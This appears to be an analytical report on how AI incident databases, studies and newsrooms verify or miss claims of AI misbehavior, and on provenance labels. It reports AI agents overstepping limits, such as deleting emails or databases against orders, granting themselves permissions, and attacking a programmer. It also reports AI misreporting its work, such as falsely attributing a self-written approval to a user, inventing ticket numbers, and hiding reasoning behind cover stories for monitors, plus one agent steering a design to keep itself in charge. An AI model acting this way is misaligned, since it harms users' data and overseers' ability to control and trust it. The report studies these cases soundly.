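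A newsroom's demand for proof can therefore keep a case out of a database that does not itself require proof. If a reporter drops a story because the company won't confirm a conversation, the database's editors may never hear of it. The databases cannot show how often this happens, because dropped stories are never published. Reporters also drop true, well-documented stories because they are dull or because readers have already seen similar ones.

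Relying on news coverage can also lead a database to count hundreds of cases as one. In March 2026, news organizations reported on a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, which found nearly 700 cases of AI systems misbehaving. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is the monitor's entry for that coverage, and it counts as one incident. The models that classified the articles labeled most of them as reporting an incident, but labeled one as reporting only a hazard, on the ground that it mentioned no direct harm.

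In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. These incidents also became a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Cases that had already made the news may have their own entries, but the others appear only as part of a total.

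Entries in the AI Incident Database vary just as much in size. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched it for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. They estimated that the 12 incidents covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, presumably nearly all from the combined cases. A company's statement about thousands of unnamed users can therefore enter the database without any transcripts.

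Mengesha and colleagues treat the database's totals as a lower bound on harm and warn against taking missing data as evidence of safety. Atherton and McGregor give researchers the same warning about sectors and countries with no recorded incidents.

Relying on companies instead of reporters creates a different gap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on company disclosures, including 21 incidents from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Labs verified most of these cases, so forgery is hardly a concern. But *Documented AI Agent Incidents* says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies withheld or failed to catch.

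### What a search of X found

In the CLTR study *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for signs of AI scheming. The study offers the best available view of what the databases miss because it drew directly on users' posts. The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and contained an image or a share link | 3,391,950 |
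| Posts left after a cheap language model removed those that looked irrelevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after the researchers merged duplicates | 698 |

The scores run from 0, for a post unrelated to the subject, to 9, for unambiguous evidence of serious scheming. A 3 means the post has some evidence, but an ordinary mistake would explain it at least as well. A 5 requires a clear transcript or screenshot, and the worrying explanation must be more plausible than the mundane one. But a post can still get a 5 if its evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or its credibility is in some doubt. A 7 requires strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert.

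Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Almost three quarters therefore only just qualified. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Because the score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior, it isn't the probability that a report is true. A score of 5 could mean strong evidence of something trivial or weak evidence of something alarming.

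Many of the incidents involved agents working on someone's computer. One deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then said the user had written the message. A third agent destroyed a company's live systems, along with two and a half years of students' submitted work. Most of the harm across the study was minor or reversible.

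Merging duplicates mattered because popular stories spread widely, and the email case alone accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software also wrongly grouped six posts about Claude deleting data, but the researchers reviewed them and found that they described six separate events. Counting those six as one would have discarded independent evidence of a recurring fault.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts passing the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. AI systems may have been misbehaving more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that more people were also using agents, and that users may have become better at reporting what they saw.

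The study also required evidence. Its search collected only posts with an image or a share link, and its scoring model was instructed to give 0 to any post without a transcript. If a user saw an agent delete her files and closed the window without saving a record, her report would not have counted, however carefully she described what happened.

The model was also instructed not to count posts by users who seemed paranoid as credible evidence of scheming. This rule is a reasonable way to remove a lot of noise, but it can also remove true reports. The study counted a case in which Grok, the chatbot on X, spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits. ChatGPT made a similarly false promise to escalate Allan Brooks's conversation. If Brooks had posted that promise at the time, the model might well have dismissed it because of his state of mind.

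### Could the scoring catch a fake?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways in which a post could mislead them. The transcript could be fake. It could be real, but the user could exaggerate or lie about what happened. An ordinary error could look like scheming. Or the transcript could come from an experiment rather than normal use.

Their safeguards are mainly instructions to the scoring model, which was told to mark down advertisements, scams, jokes and posts with unclear context, choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. It also flagged experiments so that the researchers could remove them. The researchers read many of the highest-scoring incidents and looked into the background of some. They did not routinely contact the people who had posted, but they suggest doing so for anyone who needs more certainty.

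These precautions should work fairly well against ordinary errors and obvious exaggeration, but much less well against careful forgery, because the model can judge only whether a screenshot is plausible, and a competent forger will make it plausible. One of the study's most striking examples is a screenshot that appears to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarized its reasoning. The researchers say they could not verify it and offer it only as a subject for future research.

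To find out whether the model's scores were sensible, they selected 52 posts, some with scheming-related behavior and some without. Two human experts scored each post, and the researchers averaged the results, after a discussion if the two scores were more than two points apart. Nine language models then scored every post three times. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w* × *O*) ÷ (Σ *w* × *E*)

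Here *O* is how often each pair of scores occurred, *E* is how often it would occur by chance, and *w* is the square of the gap between the two scores, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Agreement between the two humans was 0.70. Agreement between Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, and the human average was 0.77.

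This does not quite show that the model was a better judge than a person. The average of two people's ratings is easier to match than either person's ratings, because some of their individual quirks cancel out, and picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts slightly overstates its performance. More importantly, the test measured agreement about how a post looked, so a forgery that fooled both experts and the model would have counted as a success.

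The test was also too small to show how many of the 895 posts passed by mistake. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.3% of the 183,420 posts it read, about 550 posts would have passed by mistake, well over half of the total that passed. Even if it had made no such mistake on 50 weak posts, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The real rate may be far lower, since the instructions pushed the model towards low scores, though this will also have led it to reject some true reports. But the study doesn't estimate how many incidents were fake, so 698 is not a count of confirmed cases.

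Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Yellow Card reports, in which British patients describe suspected side effects of medicines. They recommend using the data to suggest hypotheses, follow trends and decide what to investigate. Those uses seem about right for evidence of this quality.

### Why are the cases missing?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database "captured only a small fraction of the incidents we identified". They give no figure, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some of the missing cases may also be fakes or misunderstandings that don't belong in the database.

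The database's definition of harm probably accounts for many of the others. In one of the 698 incidents, an AI agent admitted to recommending a design because it would keep the agent in charge. That would interest a researcher who studies scheming, but nobody lost anything, so the incident would probably fail the database's fourth question. The same goes for an agent that gave itself extra permissions and did no damage with them. A transcript certified by the company would not change the result in either case.

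Other incidents clearly involve the right kind of harm. The guide lists deleting files as an example of a consequential action by an agent, and it doesn't require the damage to be severe. If a programmer loses a folder of work and posts about it, but the incident isn't in a database, the most likely reason is that no reporter covered it and nobody submitted the post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly argue that such incidents are often technical and lack the human story that attracts news coverage. They add that databases can take weeks or months to include the cases they do cover.

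Lack of proof seems the weakest of the three explanations, at least for these cases. The study links its examples to posts on X, many of them first-hand, so an editor could trace the screenshots to the people who published them. That is usually enough for the fourth kind of source in the guide's ranking. An editor might still distrust such a post and leave it out, but the study contains no example of this.

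A researcher could test these explanations with little work, because only 182 incidents scored 6 or more. They could apply the five questions to each incident, check which are in the database, and ask the editors whether anyone had submitted the missing ones. If the editors had rejected cases of real harm because the only source was a screenshot, that would be direct evidence of dismissal for lack of proof. If nobody had submitted the missing incidents, a looser standard of evidence would make little difference, and the editors would do better to search for such posts themselves.

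## Which unverified claims about AI systems later proved true, and which proved false?

Several well-known claims that began with a screenshot or an unnamed source proved true, usually because the company admitted it within days. At least one widely believed claim was a hoax, and some remain unsettled. Reporters did much of the work of separating true claims from false ones, mostly without authenticated records.

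### How newsrooms check a claim

A reporter who sees an alarming chatbot screenshot usually contacts the person who posted it and asks for the original file or a share link. She may also look for a second witness, ask the chatbot the same question, and ask the company for comment. No single check is essential. If the company won't comment and the chatbot now responds properly, she can still publish based on the other checks.

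Newsrooms tend to have stricter rules for anonymous sources than for documents. The news agency AP's written rules (2024) allow reporters to use material from an anonymous source only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and is unavailable any other way. The source must be reliable and in a position to know the facts directly. The reporter's manager must know who the source is, approve the material and keep the name secret. AP's guidance on when to use anonymous sources tells reporters to describe the source's position and, when relevant, motive, and to explain as fully as they can how they obtained leaked documents. It bans quoting social media posts by people whose real identity is unknown. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance for broadcast journalists, asks that an unnamed source have "verifiable knowledge of the story".

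These requirements can exclude true reports. An engineer who is afraid to give her name to anyone cannot be an anonymous source for AP. But most honest sources can meet the requirements in confidence, while few can get a company to certify a log. Knowing a source's identity also helps an editor judge whether the source could have seen what she describes, which a certificate on a file would not show.

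Some newsrooms have also tried certifying images with C2PA, a technical standard that attaches a signed history to a photograph or video when the camera takes it. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes one North American newsroom where the software for importing photographs deleted this history. After the vendor fixed that, the publishing system deleted it instead. Another news organization declined to join because it thought its own name was a better guarantee. Some photographers sent to hostile places carry cameras without the standard because the data could help someone track them. An editor who required a signed history would therefore reject some of the photographs that were most dangerous to take.

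The cases below had very different kinds of evidence at the start.

| Claim | First evidence | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa gave dieting advice (May 2023) | A user's account, then screenshots | A second tester, and the charity's withdrawal of the chatbot | About a day |
| Google's AI Overviews gave absurd answers (May 2024) | Screenshots, some real and some fake | Google's admission of some and denial of others | One to two weeks |
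| Gemini told a student to die (November 2024) | A screenshot and the student's sister | Google's statement | Five days at most |
| Replit's agent deleted a database (July 2025) | A customer's posts | The chief executive's confirmation | Two days |
| Meta's rules allowed romantic chats with children (August 2025) | A leaked document | Meta's confirmation | Before publication |
| A delivery app exploited its drivers (January 2026) | An anonymous post, then a badge and documents | Signs of forgery and the companies' denials | About four days |
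| An AI agent attacked a programmer (February 2026) | A public blog post | Activity records and the operator's account, but only in part | About a week |
| Staff fear unreleased models (November 2026) | Unnamed people | Nothing so far | Still open |

### Real and fake answers from Google

In May 2024, real screenshots of Google's AI Overviews telling people to put glue on pizza and eat a rock a day spread alongside forgeries, and readers couldn't tell which were fake by how absurd they were. Google explained the rock answer by saying that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so there was little serious writing on the subject, and that a geological software company's website had republished a satirical article about it. Someone who knew only that Google had tested the product extensively might reasonably have called the rock screenshot a joke.

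Reporters could look for bad answers themselves instead of trusting strangers' screenshots, because anyone could run a search. The Associated Press, for example, asked about edible wild mushrooms, according to Value The Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*.

Repeating a search soon became a much less useful way to check whether an AI answer was real. Google announced more than a dozen changes to the feature in its post of 30 May. The New York Times (2024) tried six ordinary searches that could produce AI Overviews, such as how to clean a fabric sofa, and found that by that Friday only one still did. A reader who followed Google's advice to run the search herself that weekend could have found no AI Overview and wrongly concluded that a real answer was fake.

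Google's list of forgeries included answers about depression, which it said "never appeared". Google gave no evidence for this in the post. Its denial deserves some weight because it admitted to embarrassing answers in the same post, but it had an obvious interest in disowning the worst ones. Quartz quoted the denial but still described a viral answer suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a real AI Overviews answer, so some readers will have believed it was real.

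AI Overviews still make real errors often enough that a screenshot of one is unremarkable. The Miami Herald reported on a more recent analysis that found them accurate about nine times out of ten.

### When the company confirms

On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini told him he was "a burden on society" and ended its reply with "Please die." His sister was sitting beside him, and CBS published a screenshot.

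The sister's presence made a crude forgery less likely, but a relative is hardly an independent witness, and she couldn't rule out earlier instructions that provoked the reply. Google's response largely confirmed that the exchange was real. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024), published on 18 November, quotes the company as saying that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and reports that it was acting to prevent similar ones. Google would have had good reason to say so if it had suspected a forgery. Its statement did not explain why Gemini produced the message.

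Replit's confirmation was more explicit. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. On 18 July 2025 he posted on X that the agent had deleted his database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted the data, adding, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and an inquiry into the cause.

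The doubts were about how bad the event was. The agent had told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, but he later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked. The Stack, which was less sympathetic to Lemkin, quoted Replit's documentation to show that a rollback covers database changes. *Fast Company*, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, concluded that the event was "not a catastrophic software failure". It is also unclear who recovered the data, since Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin and *Fast Company* credits Replit.

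An attested transcript would have been excellent evidence that the agent made the false statement about the rollback, but it would not have reliably shown what had happened to the data. In this case, trying the rollback helped.

### Who wrote the attack on a programmer?

The matplotlib case took longer to investigate because the question was whether an AI agent had written a blog post on its own initiative. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun, and a blog post soon appeared under the same name accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The post was public, and nobody disputed that it existed.

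Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the code looked AI-generated and that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a sign of OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more cautious. Its reporter wrote to Shambaugh and to an address linked to the account, got no reply, and told readers there was "no way of knowing" whether this was an agent or a person pretending to be one. This caution was reasonable, because many viral posts from supposed AI agents had turned out to be human work that month, and the article still reported the allegation.

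Shambaugh then gathered better evidence and published it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog. Public activity records from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the account worked, showed MJ Rathbun active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up, so software was almost certainly doing the work. The pattern couldn't show whether somebody had sent the software a single instruction to retaliate.

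He also asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone with access to the account could do this, so it is a form of authentication that doesn't require a company's involvement or the operator's name.

The operator came forward about six days after the attack. In an account quoted in a later instalment of The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the line "Don't stand down." Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

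Shambaugh gave reasons both for and against believing that the agent acted on its own. The attack contained obvious errors, and the research and writing were too fast for a person. The agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be less likely to do. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe from the agent's. On the other hand, the operator was anonymous, could have invented the personality file, and had left the agent running for days after the attack. Someone had also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which suggests a possible profit motive, although Shambaugh suspected unrelated opportunists.

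Shambaugh was the target of the attack and had already called it autonomous, so his 75% estimate may be a little high. The missing evidence is the operator's private messages to the agent. No AI company could have supplied the full record, because the operator had switched between models from several providers. Under a rule of accepting only lab-verified reports, this one would have stayed unresolved, probably permanently.

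### A whistleblower who was a hoax

A January 2026 Reddit post shows what a demand for proof can prevent. Its author claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company and alleged that the company had rigged its platform against customers and drivers, exploiting drivers' "desperation" for cash. The allegations concerned the company's software more than a chatbot, but they resembled what an insider might report about an AI system. The post collected nearly 90,000 upvotes in four days.

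Reporters asked the Reddit poster for more evidence. An NBC News reporter sent a photograph of her own staff badge, and the poster later sent journalists what looked like an Uber Eats badge. NBC News' *A person claiming to be a food delivery company 'whistleblower'* reports that The Verge and Platformer ran the image through Google's Gemini, which found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to pictures. Uber said that Uber Eats employee badges do not exist. Casey Newton, who wrote Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, had also received supposed internal documents, which were fake too, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). A false alarm like this can damage a whole industry's reputation, and DoorDash publicly denied the allegations even though the post had not named it.

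Software for detecting AI-written text was less helpful because its results conflicted. In tests by The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, five tools rated the post as likely AI-generated, two rated it as human-written, and ChatGPT gave an inconclusive answer. AI-generated text also wouldn't prove the post false, since an honest engineer might use AI to write it, perhaps to disguise her style from her employer.

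The watermark was better evidence, but a watermark exposes a fake only if the forger used a tool that adds one, and its absence doesn't prove that an image is genuine. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support in July 2026, which detection tools identified by its watermark. When his office released a real photograph a few days later, none of the tools could prove it was genuine.

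Newsrooms caught the delivery hoax mainly by asking its author to show who he was, and none needed a certificate to do so. Someone who made the same claims without a badge or documents would have been harder to expose. AP's identity rule would still have kept him out of a story, because he could not have satisfied a manager that he worked where he claimed to.

### Evidence from inside companies

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that, in outside tests, Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual conversations even with users who were minors. A Meta spokesman called the use described in the report "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Meta did not deny the behavior, and the company changed its products after the newspaper shared its findings. Meta objected that the tests were unrepresentative, an objection that certified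 transcripts would not have answered.

Four months later, Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story in Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages erroneous and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

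The leak made "hypothetical" much harder to defend, because Meta's own staff had written examples of such conversations and marked them acceptable. The document didn't show how often these conversations took place, and outsiders couldn't check the correction because Meta declined to release the revised rules. Senator Edward Markey still cited the document in a letter urging Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots.

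A company's reply can thus authenticate a leak without exposing the source. Because Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, Reuters did not have to publish anything that might identify whoever provided it. This works when a reporter has something specific enough to ask the company about and the company is unwilling to lie about it.

Axios had less evidence to present to the companies for its report of 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Sources also described models hiding their reasoning or writing misleading "cover story" versions of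 it for human monitors.

The claim about employees' fears is better supported than the claims about the models, because people inside a company can report directly what they and their colleagues think. With more than two dozen sources, it is very unlikely that one person invented the claim. But the sources don't establish how many employees share the fear, and some may have heard the same few stories from each other. The claims about the models depend on test results that readers haven't seen. One researcher's prediction that smarter models will "be able to trick us successfully" is opinion. AP's rules would not allow opinion from an anonymous source, but Axios is not bound by them.

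Neither company denied the report in its quoted reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back. These replies are consistent with the report, but the companies could sensibly have said the same things if only a handful of employees were worried. As of early December, the matter remains unsettled. Internal test results, or a survey of staff by an outside evaluator, could help considerably to settle it.

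### Has anyone dismissed a true report as false?

NEDA's response to Sharon Maxwell is the clearest documented example. Sarah Chase, a NEDA official, called Maxwell's account of the Tessa chatbot a lie. Chase had earlier told Gizmodo that the chatbot "can't go off script", so she was probably relying on her beliefs about the software. The Daily Dot reports that Chase then asked Maxwell for screenshots, and Gizmodo reports that she briefly apologized before deleting her comments.

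Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023) quotes NEDA's chief executive as saying that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without the charity seeing such messages. That is weak evidence, because most users who get bad advice never complain. The head of Cass told Michigan Public that NEDA itself had alerted his company to the episode in early 2023, which involved an AI-generated answer. If he was right, someone at NEDA already had reason to doubt that Tessa stuck to its script.

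An official wrongly dismissed the claim but soon accepted it after seeing ordinary screenshots. NEDA had no rule requiring authentication, so the case is evidence of an official's disbelief, and of how easily a screenshot can correct it when the official is willing to look.

None of the other cases here involves a company or news outlet calling a genuine record fake. The closest case was an accident, in which Ars Technica's article on the matplotlib attack included quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. A reporter who was ill and in a hurry had mistakenly used ChatGPT's paraphrase of his blog. The site withdrew the article that same Friday. Shambaugh complained that some readers took the vaguely worded retraction to mean that the attack had not happened as he described. A true report lost credibility because someone else had covered it badly, and asking Ars Technica to state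 the exact reason for the retraction was a sensible remedy.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The cases above don't show how often true reports are dismissed, because they include a true report only if something later confirmed it. Suppose people make 100 true reports, companies later confirm ten, and one of those ten was at first dismissed. The confirmed cases suggest a dismissal rate of 10%. But the recipients of the other 90 may have believed all of them or none, so the real rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The complaints about chatbots and delusions that reached the Federal Trade Commission may be unconfirmed true reports like those 90, since the public doesn't know what became of them. The count of false reports is also incomplete, because it leaves out hoaxes that were never exposed.

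The people whose reports were confirmed also had advantages that most people lack. Lemkin was a technology investor, and Maxwell worked as a consultant on eating disorders. Shambaugh had experimented with AI agents and had hours to spend on a reply the day the attack appeared. He wrote, "The next thousand people won't be ready." Someone with no audience and no technical knowledge is less likely to get an answer from a chief executive within two days, so dismissals are probably more common than the famous cases suggest.

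Companies sometimes measure their own failures. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describes internal documents in which Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports and hoped to reduce that to 75%. A Meta spokesman said the documents Reuters had seen gave "a selective view" of its approach to fraud.

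These were reports of scams, not of harm by AI systems, and the estimate doesn't measure how many failed for lack of proof. Meta may have had too few people reading them. A Canadian military recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about her hijacked account before taking it offline, and by then at least four of her colleagues had lost money. From outside the company, she could see only that nobody answered the reports. The 96% figure became public because staff had worked out which reports were valid and someone showed Reuters the result.

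## Does the public disbelieve genuine material that carries no proof of origin?

People trust a genuine image less when it is visibly marked as having incomplete or invalid proof of origin. The evidence that they distrust a genuine image with no mark is much weaker, and it comes from experiments on photographs and news, not on chatbot transcripts.

### The fear of disbelief by default

WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use video to defend human rights, helped release an app in 2013 that recorded details about each picture a phone took and signed the file. By 2019, several companies were offering similar tools as a remedy for deepfakes. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn’t Happen* (2019), which drew on 21 interviews with toolmakers, researchers and other experts, warned of a "disbelief-by-default culture" if everyone used such tools.

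The toolmakers did not want to force anyone to use their products. But regulators and the public might come to expect the extra proof anyway and doubt material that lacks it. People without the proof would then be worse off than before the tools existed.

Many people would struggle to prove where their footage came from. The authentication apps worked best on newer phones with GPS and an internet connection, and most were available only in English. Someone filming an abuse might have a cheap disposable phone or forget to open the right app. One company, Amber, was putting its technology into American police body cameras, so at a protest only the police could authenticate their footage.

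Other people could use the tools but had good reason not to. Data showing where and when someone shot a video can lead the police to that person. Yemeni human rights advocates using the app Tella turned off the data collection because they feared this. WITNESS compares the danger to the hidden yellow dots that color printers add to every page, which helped investigators identify Reality Winner as the source of a leaked American intelligence report in 2017.

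Authentication has also helped people whom others doubted. Muhammad Najem, a 15-year-old in Syria, was accused of lying about his location. He began recording with the app Truepic, and Al Jazeera and other outlets carried one of his videos. His case supports both sides, since the app helped him get heard, but he needed it because people would not take his word.

WITNESS also doubted that viewers would interpret an authenticity tick correctly. In 2012, a photograph of a flooded McDonald's went viral as a picture of Hurricane Sandy. The photograph was real, so it could have received a tick, but it showed an art installation from 2009. Twitter and YouTube users had already taken ticks that confirmed an account's identity as endorsements.

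Some feared that jurors would come to expect forensic proof that many people can't afford. In a dispute with the actor's former wife, Johnny Depp's lawyer had already attacked photographs because they contained "no metadata" showing when they were taken. Under American rules, a witness can still vouch for a photograph, but jurors who expect metadata may give little weight to a photograph without it.

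WITNESS still supported the tools, but wanted authentication to be "a signal rather than the signal of trust" and wanted people to be free to opt out without suffering for it. This position seems sensible, but the argument for it is a prediction. Interviews can establish who would have trouble using an app, but not whether viewers would trust a picture less because it had no mark.

### What an incomplete mark does to trust

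*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested how viewers react to provenance marks. In the study, 595 people in the United States and Britain saw an imitation Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same items again, this time with a small icon on each that opened its signed history. The icons followed C2PA, a standard some newsrooms have tried.

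About half the participants saw only normal icons, and the others saw a mixture of normal, incomplete and invalid ones. "Incomplete" meant that someone had edited the file with software that did not update its history, and "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the history. The researchers did not explain these terms, because social media companies often introduce new labels without explaining them.

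The table gives the average change between the two rounds for honest items, meaning those that really showed what the claim said.

| Icon on an honest item | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal icons | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
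| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

Some loss of trust after an invalid mark is reasonable, because tampering suggests someone wanted to hide something. An incomplete mark often has an innocent cause, such as old editing software, yet it lowered an honest item's rating by half a point. Feng and colleagues think people mistook a statement about the record for a statement about the picture. One participant suggested changing "incomplete credentials" to something "more condemning", such as "unreliable source". Participants nonetheless rated their understanding of the icons at 4.1 out of 5.

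The icons also helped people recognize fakes. When the history showed that someone had combined several images to deceive, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. A platform might reasonably accept some loss of trust in honest pictures to get that benefit.

The result for incomplete marks on genuine material comes from a single news article, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Asking people to rate the same items twice may also have encouraged them to change their answers. But the effect remains in a comparison that avoids this problem, where trust in the article fell by 0.48 points more among people who saw it with an incomplete mark than among those who saw it with a normal one. The coalition behind C2PA funded the research, and two authors worked at Adobe, so the team had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

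An incomplete mark shows a gap to viewers who may never have thought about provenance, but an ordinary screenshot with no mark does not. Every item in the second round had an icon, so the experiment did not test an unmarked picture among marked ones, which is the situation WITNESS feared. Normal icons did earn slightly more trust, by 0.08 points, in feeds that also contained incomplete and invalid ones. If people judge a mark by comparing it with those around it, they may judge a missing mark the same way.

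These results also suggest that partial authentication could be worse for an honest person than none. If software removes or invalidates the signature on a witness's photograph, viewers might trust the photograph less than they would in a feed where nothing was marked.

### Do unlabeled pictures lose when others gain?

A much larger experiment, published in 2026, tested marks on news photographs. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States previews of six news articles. Three came from an outlet that people in that country generally trust and three from one they trust less, such as BBC News and The Sun in Britain. Each set of three had one of four treatments:

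- no label
- a logo only
- a label with the image's source, date and location
- a full label that also described how the outlet had verified the image and what edits it had made

Trust in the outlet, on a seven-point scale, was 0.13 points higher with the logo than with no label, 0.29 higher with the source details and 0.50 higher with the full label. In the United States, the logo alone did not increase trust. The labels increased trust slightly more for the less trusted outlets than for the others.

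Trattner and colleagues describe these differences as gains for labeled images. That is the most natural reading, but the differences could also arise because people who have seen labels begin to distrust images without them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group assigned to see no labels at all. Most people who rated an unlabeled set also saw a labeled one, before or after it. The researchers measured trust in each outlet at the start, but they report later changes only relative to the unlabeled condition, so their results would not show a fall in trust in that condition.

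The experiment therefore neither found a loss of trust in unlabeled images nor ruled one out. The researchers have shared their data, so it may be possible to check whether people rated unlabeled images lower after seeing a labeled set than when they saw the unlabeled set first. Lower ratings would be evidence for WITNESS's forecast.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, came closer to testing genuine material without a mark. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, with either a real news agency photograph or a closely matched AI-generated image. Some participants in each group also saw a line stating the picture's source. The researchers then asked participants whether the picture was AI-generated.

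Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 42.9% of those who saw it with the credit. If the four groups were about equal in size, a gap of at least 4.3 percentage points would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that a missing credit matters. The credit was also a line of small print, which is much less noticeable than a full provenance label.

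More notably, many people doubted a real photograph in either case. They were almost exactly as likely to suspect it as to suspect the unlabeled AI image (45.8%). But the question allowed only "yes" or "no", so some of this apparent disbelief may be guesses by people who had no idea.

The missing credit made little difference to newsletter sign-ups. Among people who saw the uncredited photograph, 36.5% asked for the outlet's newsletter, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other groups. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive this behavior, but they did not assign those beliefs at random. People who already disliked the article may have been quicker to suspect its photograph.

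### Why warning labels have the opposite effect

Many platforms label material as AI-generated rather than as authentic, which tends to make people believe unlabeled material more. This doesn't contradict WITNESS, because what people infer from a missing label depends on whether the label would have marked the material as AI-generated or as authentic.

Suppose a feed contains 50 genuine posts and 50 fakes. If the platform puts a warning on half the fakes, 50 of the 75 unlabeled posts (67%) are genuine. If it instead puts a proof-of-origin label on half the genuine posts, only 25 of the 75 unlabeled posts (33%) are genuine. Compared with a feed without labels, a reader should therefore trust an unlabeled post more in the first case and less in the second.

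The second effect is tiny while proof labels are rare, and attested chatbot transcripts are still rare. It would grow if signing became normal, the change that worried WITNESS.

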